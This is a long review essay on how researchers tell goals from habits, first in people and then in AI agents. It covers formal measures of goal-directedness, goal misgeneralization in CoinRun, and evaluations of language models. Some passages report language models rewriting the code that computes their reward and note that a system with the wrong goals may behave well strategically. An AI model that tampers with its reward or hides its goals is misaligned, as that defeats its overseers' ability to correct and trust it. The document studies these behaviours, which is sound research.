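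These results would count against Hommel's explanation of how people select actions, but not against the claim that every action satisfies some criterion. To test whether a wish to be fast explains a particular mistake, researchers could pay people only for accuracy, tell them so, and check whether they make fewer incorrect practised responses. If such responses persisted, the wish to be fast would be a poor explanation for them.

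### Other explanations of the professor's mistake

Moors and colleagues keep the stimulus-driven and goal-directed processes of traditional theories but reverse their roles. *Toward an increased understanding of suboptimal behavior from a goal-directed perspective* explains that traditional theories make the stimulus-driven process the default, with the goal-directed process intervening when people have enough time, attention and motivation. In Moors and colleagues' 2017 model, repetition strengthens both processes, and both can operate automatically. They compete in parallel, and the goal-directed process usually wins, even when people act against their stated goals.

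For Moors and colleagues, a goal-directed process selects the response with the highest expected utility, which depends on how likely each outcome is and how much the person values it. Suppose getting into the building is worth 10 to the professor, and the effort of walking subtracts 1 for the old door and 3 for the open one. Before the renovation, both doors were certain to let him in, so the old door was worth 9 and the open one 7. Now the old door won't let him in, so it is worth −1. If he is distracted and his old expectation comes to mind first, he will still value the old door at 9 and walk there, a goal-directed choice based on outdated information.

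This explanation predicts that the professor should do better with more time or a reminder. It becomes harder to distinguish from a habit account if old values, as well as old expectations, can come to mind first. A person might then pursue an outcome she no longer wants. Unlike someone with a simple habit, she would be acting on a representation of an outcome, but she would fail the desire criterion.

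Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska go further in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven* (2020), arguing that habits respond to changes in how much people value a goal and how likely they think they are to attain it. Habits may adjust more slowly, which they attribute to people paying less attention to the consequences of routine actions. On this account, the professor should correct himself once he pays attention to where his route now leads. Wood and colleagues take the position to imply instead that he still had a goal of using the old entrance, which overrode his goal of using the new one.

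According to Wood and colleagues, the familiar walk across campus directly brings the old route to mind. A habit may help a person achieve a goal without depending on that goal each time. They cite a study of students who moved to a new university. When the setting stayed similar, for example because both universities had an indoor track, students with strong exercise habits kept exercising regardless of their intentions. When the setting changed, only those who strongly intended to exercise continued. The study found the same pattern for watching television.

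In another study that Wood and colleagues review, frequent runners recognised words such as "running" faster after researchers flashed the names of their usual running places too briefly for them to notice. Showing them their own goals for running had no such effect. This is good evidence that places can bring an action to mind without the help of a goal. It does not show that the runners would start running without any goal, since thinking of an action is only one step towards performing it. Wood and colleagues themselves say that people can override a habit if they have enough motivation and opportunity.

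*Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change* concludes from this view that changing people's intentions should have little effect on their habits, so interventions should change the surroundings that trigger the habits or reward people for forming new ones. The professor might therefore benefit more from taking another path to the building than from resolving to remember the closed door.

### Can anyone show that a habit has no goal?

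Wood and colleagues object to goal-based explanations mainly because nobody can refute them: however many goals researchers rule out, a defender can suggest another. In the cinema study, for example, neither hunger nor liking the popcorn explained why people with strong habits ate it when it was stale. Jan De Houwer suggested that these people might value popcorn as part of going to the cinema. Wood and colleagues reply that they should then have reported liking it more. That reply is not decisive, because someone can dislike stale popcorn and still enjoy having something to eat during a film.

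The objection that goal-based explanations are too hard to refute succeeds against the general claim that every action must have some goal. It is less convincing against a specific explanation, because researchers can test it by removing the proposed goal. Habit theorists face a similar risk. Wood and colleagues suggest that devaluation experiments often fail to find habits because participants override them. This explanation would be very hard to refute without independent evidence that the habits exist.

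Wood and colleagues looked for such a sign in the response times from De Houwer's three 2018 experiments, in which participants changed their key presses after learning that the points had changed. Participants responded more slowly to the items meant to encourage habits than to the others. The estimates imply that the difference was about 200 milliseconds at first and almost disappeared over 36 trials. They conclude that participants had to hold back their old responses.

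The delay could also reflect the time participants needed to replace an old belief with a new one. The analysis covered only trials after the change, so the items meant to encourage habits may have been harder throughout. De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) reply in *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* that the reanalysis is misleading and that a more detailed analysis supports goal-directed explanations. The response times are therefore not clear evidence of hidden habits.

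### Repetition, reward and outdated goals

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's computational model separates goals from habits. As Wood and colleagues describe it, a goal module selects actions by the value of their outcomes, while a habit module favours actions the person has often repeated, whatever they led to. An arbiter weighs the two. In this model, the professor walks to the old door because he has done so many times, and repeatedly using the new one should eventually correct the mistake.

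| Account | What counts as a goal | Why the professor goes to the old door | What should help him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hommel and Wiers | A set of active selection criteria | The old door seems fastest and easiest | Caring more about accuracy than speed |
| Moors and colleagues | A valued outcome that he expects an action to produce | An outdated expectation comes to mind first | More time or a reminder |
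| Kruglanski and Szumowska | An outcome that he values and thinks he can attain | He pays little attention to the consequences of a routine action | Attending to where the route leads |
| Wood and colleagues | A desired outcome, whether or not he is aware of pursuing it | The familiar surroundings bring the route to mind | Different surroundings |
| Miller and colleagues | An outcome whose value guides the goal module | He has taken the route many times | Repeating the new route |

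A reminder would probably help the professor on any of these accounts, so researchers need a test that distinguishes them. They could have two groups of employees use a door equally often for several months, with free coffee behind it for only one group. They would then stop the coffee, close the door, and make sure everyone knew about both changes. If only repetition strengthens habits, the two groups should go to the closed door equally often. Wood and colleagues think habits form largely through rewarded repetition, so they might expect more mistakes from the coffee group. Moors and colleagues would expect no difference if employees used the coffee's current value, but more mistakes from the coffee group if its old value came to mind first.

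A different slip helps separate outdated beliefs from outdated desires. Discover's *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?* describes someone who sets out for the shops but drives to work instead. Unlike the professor, this driver may be right about where the route leads, because the road still goes to his workplace, but he doesn't want to go there today.

A man who sets out for the shops but drives towards work may have forgotten his plan and be driving to work on purpose, or he may still intend to go shopping while the familiar road triggers his usual turns. Just after he takes a turn that leads only to work, a passenger could ask him where he is going. If he says "to work", he was probably pursuing an outdated goal. If he says "to the shops", and knows where the turn leads, habit is the better explanation. The question might remind him of his plan, so researchers would have to ask many drivers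 and treat any single answer with caution.

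## Formal definitions of goal-directedness in agents

Unlike a person, a thermostat cannot report a goal, so researchers in artificial intelligence have looked for definitions of goal-directedness that apply to any system whose behaviour they can observe or model. Many of these researchers work on AI safety and worry about systems that competently pursue goals their designers never intended.

Under some definitions, a system is goal-directed to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it maximises a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Under others, a system is goal-directed if it would behave differently when the value of an outcome, or the effects of its actions, changed. Devaluation and contingency degradation both test for this kind of adaptation.

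### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The idea behind fit comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. The measure is

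MEG(π) = max E[Σ (log π\*(D | Pa) − log(1/n))].

- π is the mouse's policy, the probability with which it makes each move in each situation.
- D is a decision, Pa is the information available when the mouse makes it, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all the decisions.
- π\* is a model of how an agent with the proposed utility function would behave. For every level of utility that an agent could achieve on average, there is a model that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. The models therefore cover incompetent agents as well as competent ones.
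- log π\*(D | Pa) is the model's accuracy. It is 0 if the model was certain of the move the mouse made, and falls further below 0 the less likely the model thought that move was.
- log(1/n) is the accuracy of guessing at random, which the formula subtracts.
- E is the average over what the mouse actually does, and "max" means that only the most accurate model counts.

For a single decision, the models follow the exponential choice rule from Daw and colleagues' work, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's utility. A higher β describes a more competent agent.

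Suppose the proposed utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse always moves towards the cheese, the best model predicts every move with certainty, and the score is 0 − log(1/2), or 0.69. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, which requires a β of log 2. Its average accuracy is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50, and the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. If the mouse moves at random, no model does better than guessing, and the score is 0. The logarithms are natural, so scores are in nats (0.69 nats equal 1 bit).

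MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is twice as likely to make that move as one that moves at random, so one such move provides ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of evidence. Ten such moves provide 6.9 nats, or odds of about 1,000 to 1.

MEG does not distinguish between pursuing a goal and avoiding it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention making the score negative whenever a policy earns less than random behaviour would, but leave out the sign for simplicity. This omission matters a great deal once an outcome has lost its value.

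### A planner and a habit with the same score

In the earlier example, action A earns outcome X, worth 10, and action B earns outcome Y, worth 6. A planner and an agent with stored values both choose A every time, so both score 0.69 on MEG. MEG depends only on what an agent does, and no measure of that kind could distinguish the two agents at this point.

Then X falls to 0 while the agents are away from the two actions. On their next choice, the planner takes B and the habitual agent takes A.

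| Agent | First choice after devaluation | MEG, new values | Signed MEG, new values | Signed MEG, old values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | B | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Stored habit | A | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

The unsigned scores are still the same because the habit now looks strongly directed at the worse outcome. The signed scores show that the planner fits the new values while the habit fits the old ones, which is the difference a devaluation test is meant to reveal.

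Researchers can also distinguish the agents with a single score that covers behaviour before and after the change. Suppose X is worth 10 half the time and 0 the other half, and the agent knows which before it chooses. The planner takes the better option in both conditions and scores 0.69. The agent with the habit takes A in both and scores about 0.02. No single value of β predicts its choices well, because a model that gives A the higher probability when X is worth 10 gives B the higher probability when X is worth 0.

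MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG's main drawback is its failure to generalise beyond the conditions in which it was computed, and they suggest that computing it on behaviour after interventions might help. This in effect adds a devaluation test to the measure, but it has the same weakness as that test, because the agent that stored separate values for hunger and fullness would score 0.69 across both conditions without predicting any outcome.

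### Whether behaviour would change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a rock against an earlier measure of fit. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. The example also works against MEG. If the rock could have been either of two sizes and only one of them blocks the pipe, it scores 0.69 nats, the same as the mouse that always finds the cheese. A rock with a thousand possible sizes would score 6.9 nats, so treating 0.69 as weak evidence would not solve the problem.

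Kenton and colleagues propose instead that an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D). This choice affects which square it ends up in (X), which affects whether it gets the cheese (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9.

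If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, the probability is 0.30, so it should go right.

The causal graph has two layers. The lower layer has arrows from D to X and from X to U. The upper layer has a "mechanism" for each variable, which determines how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for D is the mouse's decision rule, the one for X is the slipperiness of the ice, and the one for U is where the cheese tends to be. Experimenters change one mechanism at a time and check whether the decision rule changes.

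- They make the cheese more likely to be on the left, with a probability of 0.9. Going right now succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, so the mouse should go left.
- They put the cheese back and change the ice so that the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.25. Going right again succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and the mouse should again go left.

Moving the cheese resembles outcome devaluation, because the mouse can still reach the right-hand square but has less reason to go there. Changing the ice resembles contingency degradation. It lowers ΔP for reaching the right-hand square from 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 to −0.5.

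Ordinary contingency degradation would reduce ΔP only to zero, which might not change this mouse's behaviour. With a 50 per cent chance of slipping, the mouse finds the cheese half the time whichever way it moves, and Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent breaks ties in a fixed order. The mouse could therefore keep going right. A rat in the same position presses less, presumably because pressing takes more effort than not pressing, whereas the mouse's two moves take the same effort.

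Two further tests identify what the agent wants for its own sake. Suppose the experimenters stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The experimenters also cut the link between the mouse's choice and its position. If the mouse's decision rule still changes when they move the cheese, the change cannot be for the sake of anything the choice causes.

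The pigeon that pecked at a signal for food would fail this last test. It pecks when food follows the signal and stops when it does not, even if pecking has no effect. Its behaviour changes with the food supply but not because of what pecking does, so the test gives the same result as the belief criterion.

MEG is less good at distinguishing a means from an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an action can affect a target only through an intermediate variable, MEG is at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. A rat that presses a lever for pellets therefore scores at least as high for moving the lever as for getting pellets. To find out which the rat wants, an experimenter has to disconnect the lever from the pellets.

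### Learning before the test

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Similarly, a policy learned by reinforcement and then frozen is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

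Kenton and colleagues also let learning finish before they look for an effect. In their example, the mouse plays the game repeatedly under each set of conditions, and they compare its behaviour once it has settled. An extinction test is designed to exclude this kind of learning.

The model-free agent fails the devaluation test on its first choice but switches to B after receiving the worthless X a few times. A researcher who looked only at its settled behaviour would therefore conclude that it had adapted, while psychologists would call the same behaviour a habit that later experience corrected.

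Even with retraining, whether the agent adapts can depend on how it explores. Suppose X and Y keep their values, but A now leads to Y and B to X. If the agent always takes the action with the higher stored value, its value for A falls from 10 to 8, then 7, then 6.5, approaching 6 without going below it. Its stored value for B is 6, so it never tries B or learns that B now earns 10. An agent that follows the exponential rule will sometimes choose B and learn its new value.

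A test of the belief and desire criteria is informative when the agent learns about the change without being retrained. Kenton and colleagues allow for this with people, who can usually adapt when told that their actions now have different consequences. But the definition also covers learning by trial and error, so a claim that a system adapts is incomplete unless it includes how the system learned of the change.

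The definition becomes very broad if it includes the process that created the agent. Evolution would presumably have produced different eyelids if blinking had let dust in, so a protective blink would be goal-directed when taken together with evolution. Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them. Looking at the creator is a reasonable way to explain why a thermostat works, but it explains little about what controls the thermostat now.

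### Several goals, or any goal at all

Hommel and Wiers objected that experimenters who remove one reward may overlook the other reasons for an action. A measure of fit such as MEG has the same problem if researchers propose the wrong utility function. For example, a mouse might go to the cheese when it is hungry and to another mouse when it is not, and be hungry half the time. The cheese and the other mouse each appear on the left or right at random. The mouse moves towards the cheese on 75 per cent of trials, because the other mouse is sometimes on the same side. Its MEG is only 0.13 for cheese and 0.13 for company. A utility function that values cheese when the mouse is hungry and company when it is not predicts every move and raises the score to 0.69.

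MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score can be misleadingly low if an agent is pursuing something that nobody has thought to measure. They argue that a low score shows a lack of evidence, and that the agent may still have goals. They also extend the measure to cases where the utility function is unknown. The researcher chooses a set of variables that the agent might care about, and the agent's score is the highest it gets for any utility function of those variables.

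A definition based on utility functions risks counting everything as goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the variables include the agent's own actions, since some utility function rewards exactly what the agent does. A language model would then look perfectly goal-directed towards the text it produces. The researchers avoid this by leaving out the actions and considering only their effects.

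That remedy does not help in the example with A and B. After devaluation, the agent with the habit still chooses A and gets X every time. A utility function that ranks X above Y fits this perfectly, so the agent scores 0.69. Using that function to explain the choice is the formal equivalent of saying that a person who failed a devaluation test must still have liked the popcorn. A measure over all utility functions is about as broad as Hommel and Wiers's definition. To rule out a preference for X, researchers need separate evidence of what the agent values, such as ratings.

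The two versions of the measure can give very different results, as an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows. An agent had to reach a goal on a 4-by-10 grid without falling off a cliff. When it made 10 per cent of its moves at random, it scored 2.4 when measured against its intended reward, but 26.1 against the best utility function that a neural network could find. This is probably because a few random steps near the cliff greatly reduce the agent's reward. The most random agents that earn equally little move quite differently, so models based on the intended reward predict its careful route badly.

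Enlarging the goal from one square to four lowered an optimal agent's score for the official reward from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies do well when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. The agent's score for the best utility function found stayed between about 32 and 35, as the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted only those. The search for a utility function was imperfect, since for the one-square goal it found none that scored as high as the official reward.

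Another remedy is to prefer simple utility functions. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, describe two earlier proposals. Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device, and can weight each utility function by 2^(−λl), where l is the length of its description and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 1, a utility function that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Vanessa Kosoy compares the complexity of a utility function with that of the simplest policy that achieves at least as much utility as the agent does. A utility function that merely lists everything an agent does is about as complex as the agent's policy, so it gives almost no evidence that the agent is goal-directed.

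Xu and Rivera themselves ask how many goals a policy would suit. They compare how likely the policy is to arise in two ways:

G(π) = P(π | near-optimal for a random reward function) / P(π | random policy).

They estimate this ratio, G, by training a classifier to predict how a policy arose. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that the policy is near-optimal for some randomly chosen reward, G is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

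In a single choice between A and B, half of all random reward functions favour A, and half of all random policies choose it. Always choosing A therefore gets a G of 1, which is no evidence of goal-directedness. The planner and the agent with the habit both get this score. The measure can avoid counting everything as goal-directed, but it can only detect goal-directedness in longer problems. In 10,000 small simulated environments, Xu and Rivera found that near-optimal policies were less likely to stay in one place and more likely to pass through states with many ways out. Sparse rewards depend on only a few states or steps, so they call for looking further ahead. Xu and Rivera's classifiers could not reliably tell policies that suit sparse rewards from policies that suit rewards spread over every step.

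Kenton and colleagues can deal with several goals more directly, because an agent in their graph may have more than one utility variable. For the person at the cinema, popcorn is worth 10: 3 for relieving hunger, 5 for the taste and 2 for the company. Sweets are worth 4. Removing any one of these motives leaves popcorn worth at least 5, so she still chooses it. But their procedure also varies each factor while holding the others at different settings. If the taste is already spoiled, popcorn is worth 5, and removing the company lowers that to 3. She then switches to sweets, which shows that company was one of her motives. Other combinations would reveal the remaining two. However, the number of combinations grows quickly, and experimenters must be able to arrange each one.

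These definitions can identify curiosity as a goal only if what the agent learns is one of the variables. In a version of the card experiment, an experimenter deals two hidden cards, shows the participant one and lets her press a key to see either card. She earns no points. If she always presses the key for the card she has not seen, her MEG for points is 0, because she cannot affect them, but her MEG for learning something new is 0.69. If the experimenter swaps the keys and tells her, she changes which key she presses, so she also counts as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. If the graph omitted what she learns, their procedure would treat whatever leads to it, such as the picture on the screen, as what she wants.

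### Whether there is a fact of the matter

All these verdicts depend on someone's choice of variables. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Much of Rajcic and Søgaard's case concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or any food. It might want to eat now, or to stop another mouse from eating. They argue that there is no general way to tell whether a system is directed towards a goal or towards the same goal with an added condition. If several descriptions predict behaviour equally well, each in its own context, nothing makes one of them the true description.

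They also doubt that the models would work in realistic settings. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Working out their strategies quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. *Discovering Agents* includes cases with several agents, but its procedure gets some of them wrong. For example, if a robot and a person share the same utility, the procedure treats all their decisions as belonging to one agent.

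Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are less convincing. They argue that if there is no cheese, a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese, so any agent would count as goal-directed towards things it cannot influence. MEG is 0 for every policy in this case, as they acknowledge in a footnote, but they take this to mean that all behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. A score of 0 is more naturally read as no evidence that the mouse wants cheese, just as a rat with no lever gives no evidence about whether it wants pellets.

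Looking inside a system might seem to avoid the problem of description. Xu and Rivera tried this with LLaMA-2-7B, a language model released by Meta. They trained two versions on mathematics problems, one using a training signal from a single random token (word fragment) in each text and the other using every token. A classifier learned to distinguish the two versions by their internal activations. It also gave sensible results for models trained on a different set of problems, and placed models trained on ten tokens between the other two.

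Rajcic and Søgaard object that this approach assumes sparse training corresponds to goal-directedness. They add that different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a classifier trained on some of them may fail on others. A goal also doesn't have to be fully represented inside the system. For example, a mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow.

They support the objection with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but their classifiers did no better than chance at identifying a network's task from its weights. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, who used activations instead of raw weights. Networks with very different weights can compute the same thing, so a task may be hard to recognise from a network's weights but easy to recognise from its activations. The experiment also tested only whether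 classifiers could tell one goal from another, not whether they could tell a goal-directed system from one without goals.

The objection about sparse training is stronger. The classifier detected how a model had been trained, and Xu and Rivera did not show that the models it rated as more goal-directed pursued anything. A model that learns from one token per text also receives far less information than one that learns from every token, so the classifier may have detected how much each model had learned.

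The best reply to the wider argument is that a measurement can depend on a choice of variables and still be objective. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. Someone has to choose which speed to measure, but their choice does not change what either speed is. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame researchers use to describe a system. Within a given frame, whether the system adapts to a particular change is a matter of fact.

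Experiments can also narrow down the description of a goal. To find out whether a mouse wants cheese or merely something yellow, a researcher can offer it white cheese and yellow plastic. No practical experiment can settle every such difference, but a researcher can show that an action is goal-directed without knowing exactly what its goal is. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed the lever less after the sugar pellets became repulsive, although nobody knows whether the rats had wanted the sweetness or the calories.

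Combining several kinds of evidence would make a verdict less dependent on any one model. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) sets out criteria for explaining why an artificial agent fails to respond to devaluation. Excess habit is the better explanation if the failure appears only after long training, the agent's knowledge of what its actions produce is intact, and silencing the path from cue to response restores its sensitivity to devaluation. If the failure also appears after short training, that knowledge is impaired, and silencing does not help, the agent's goal-directed control is at fault. The silencing test works only if researchers can tell the habitual and goal-directed components apart. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns in its discussion of safety that a system with the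 wrong goals may behave well because doing so is useful to it, which is a practical reason to look beyond behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations, where researchers can study features such as persistence without first deciding what the goal is. But a simulation could not distinguish planning from habit either unless it changed the value of an outcome.

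The table applies the definitions to four systems, each making one choice between two options. In the changed condition, the thermostat's heater cools the room, outcome X is worthless to the habit and the planner, and the curious agent's two keys are swapped. Each agent learns of the change before it chooses, except the thermostat, which has no way to find out. The MEG scores are unsigned, and the combined score weights the normal and changed conditions equally.

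| System | Proposed goal | MEG before the change | Combined MEG | Adapts on the first choice? | Adapts after retraining or redesign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A comfortable room | 0.69 | 0 | No | Yes, if its designers know of the change |
| Stored habit | The more valuable outcome | 0.69 | 0.02 | No | Yes, if it can still learn |
| Planner | The more valuable outcome | 0.69 | 0.69 | Yes | Yes |
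| Curious agent that plans | Seeing a new card | 0.69 (0 if the proposed goal is points) | 0.69 (0 for points) | Yes | Yes |

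## Testing trained AI systems for goals

When a rat presses a lever for food, the pellet both strengthens the pressing and is something the rat wants. In a trained AI system, the signal that shaped the behaviour can differ from what the system pursues. The training signal is a number that a program or a person assigns to the system's behaviour. The training algorithm uses it to adjust the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. When training ends, the signal usually stops and the weights stay fixed. *Two notions of a goal* points out that the system then chooses actions without learning from reward, whereas people continue to do both at the same time. Calling such a system "sensitive to reward" may mean that the signal shaped it, or that it now acts to obtain something, which may or may not be the signal.

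### Training reward and pursued goals

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that training a system with reward does not generally make it pursue reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to repeat what it has just done, such as spotting rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button changes its behaviour and that it could press the button itself. But it has never earned reward by trying to get the button pressed, so its training gives it no particular tendency to try. If it wants a tidy room, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press the button instead of tidying.

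Training favours systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it equally favours systems that seek anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain place, and that place has the only red object in sight, agents that seek reward, the place or red things would all do equally well in training. Theorems show that some algorithms will eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward, but Turner thinks these results have little bearing on real systems, because a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

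Turner limits the argument to model-free methods that adjust a network's choices directly. He expects some systems to develop a weaker, secondary interest in reward, and he allows that other algorithms might produce systems that mainly seek it. Broad training could encourage this, because reward is one of the few things that tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common. A planner that predicts its own training signal and picks the action with the highest prediction would pursue the signal by design. Turner also had not analysed systems that start as language models, which may have been trained on text about rewards before they receive any.

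Some evidence suggests that language models can learn to act on the reward signal itself. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* describes a study by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks in which they could get the reward without doing the work. The models then occasionally rewrote a mock-up of the code that computed their reward. They may have done this to get more reward or out of a learned habit of taking shortcuts.

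Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer" suggests testing a system by offering it a choice between getting reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without getting reward. A reward optimizer reliably takes the reward. However, Turner applies the label even to systems with no internal representation of reward, so a system that only repeats a practised shortcut could qualify. To show that the system expects and wants reward, researchers would have to change the reward it can expect and see whether its choice changes.

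### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the rewarded outcome from something that had always accompanied it. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which it starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

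An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes collect it by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but the baseline for collecting it by accident was 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at a random position in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level could find coins anywhere.

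Moving the coin is closer to changing the link between action and outcome than to devaluing the outcome, because the coin was still worth 10 but running to the end no longer reliably reached it. In a devaluation test, the coin would stay at the end and become worthless. This agent would have failed such a test whatever it had learned. Its weights were fixed, it had no memory and it saw only the screen, so it had no way to find out that the coin had lost its value.

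The experiment therefore leaves open whether the agent had the wrong goal or a habit. It may have been trying to reach the right-hand end, or it may have learned to respond to each screen by moving right and jumping, without predicting where this would lead. Langosco and colleagues ruled out the goal of reaching the end wall by letting the agent pass through it. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But a habit of moving right would produce the same behaviour.

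They also examined the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The agent still ran past these positions, which is possible because the critic guides training but does not choose actions. This result shows that finding a value inside a network does not establish that the value controls what the network does.

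Some of the group's other experiments are better explained by the agent having learned a wrong goal. An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner in new mazes even when the cheese was elsewhere. Getting to a corner of an unfamiliar maze often requires detours, so a simple habit of moving up and right would not be enough. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and was trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It may have come to want keys for their own sake, or it may have picked them up out of habit.

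The difference between a wrong goal and a habit matters for safety because, if someone blocks the usual route, an agent with the wrong goal should look for another way to reach it, whereas an agent with a habit may get stuck. Langosco and colleagues used a formal test to separate policies that still act capably from ones that break down. In a small grid, the test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that got stuck when its starting point moved. But like other measures of fit, the test would also give a high score to a habit that always led to the old location.

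### Planning learned from model-free training

The training method does not determine how a system chooses. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next. At each step, the network received its previous action and the resulting reward. A model-free rule adjusted the network's weights over many versions of a task. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network.

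In their version of the two-step task, each first action led to its usual state 80 per cent of the time. After a reward in the less likely state, the network tended to switch to the other first action, as a planner would. Its prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89) and were almost unrelated to those of a model-free one (r² below 0.001).

The network could do this with fixed weights because it kept track of recent events in its internal activity. Reward changed the weights during training, and during the test it indicated which state was currently rewarded. To run an extinction test on this network, a researcher would have to withhold the reward input, because freezing the weights does not stop the network from learning.

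Even so, the network may not have planned in the full sense. It was trained on many versions of the same task, so it could have learned the best response to each combination of state and reward, much as an agent can learn separate values for hunger and fullness. To rule this out, researchers would have to test it with a change unlike any in its training.

Training can also make an agent less flexible. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) simulated contingency degradation, in which rewards stop depending on the agent's actions. The simulated agent had two policies, one flexible and one that gradually came to copy it. It reduced its responding quickly after short training but more slowly after long training. The length of training alone can therefore change an agent's result on this test.

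### Whether language models use their abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a goal it has been given. This avoids treating a model that lacks an ability as one that lacks a goal. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀),

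where R is the model's average performance, R₀ is the average for random actions, and R\* is the best average that a system with the same relevant abilities could achieve. Suppose random choices produce a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would produce 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17.1 cm. GD is then 2.1/3, or 0.7. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

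Everitt and colleagues estimated R\* by testing the models on separate parts of each task and simulating what they could achieve by combining those abilities. They used four tasks with three to five simulated blocks:

- In the information-gathering task, the model measured blocks and then built the tallest tower it could from two of them.
- In the cognitive-effort task, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
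- In the planning task, it also had to build the towers. One action in five was replaced by a random one, and a random passage from Wikipedia sometimes appeared as a distraction.
- The combined task was the same, except that the model had to measure the blocks first.

Measurements were noisy, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the standard error is 0.8 cm for a single measurement and 0.2 cm for the average of 16. Repeated measurement therefore improves accuracy, but the models often stopped early. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Two of its readings differed by only 0.12 cm, far less than the likely error in either.

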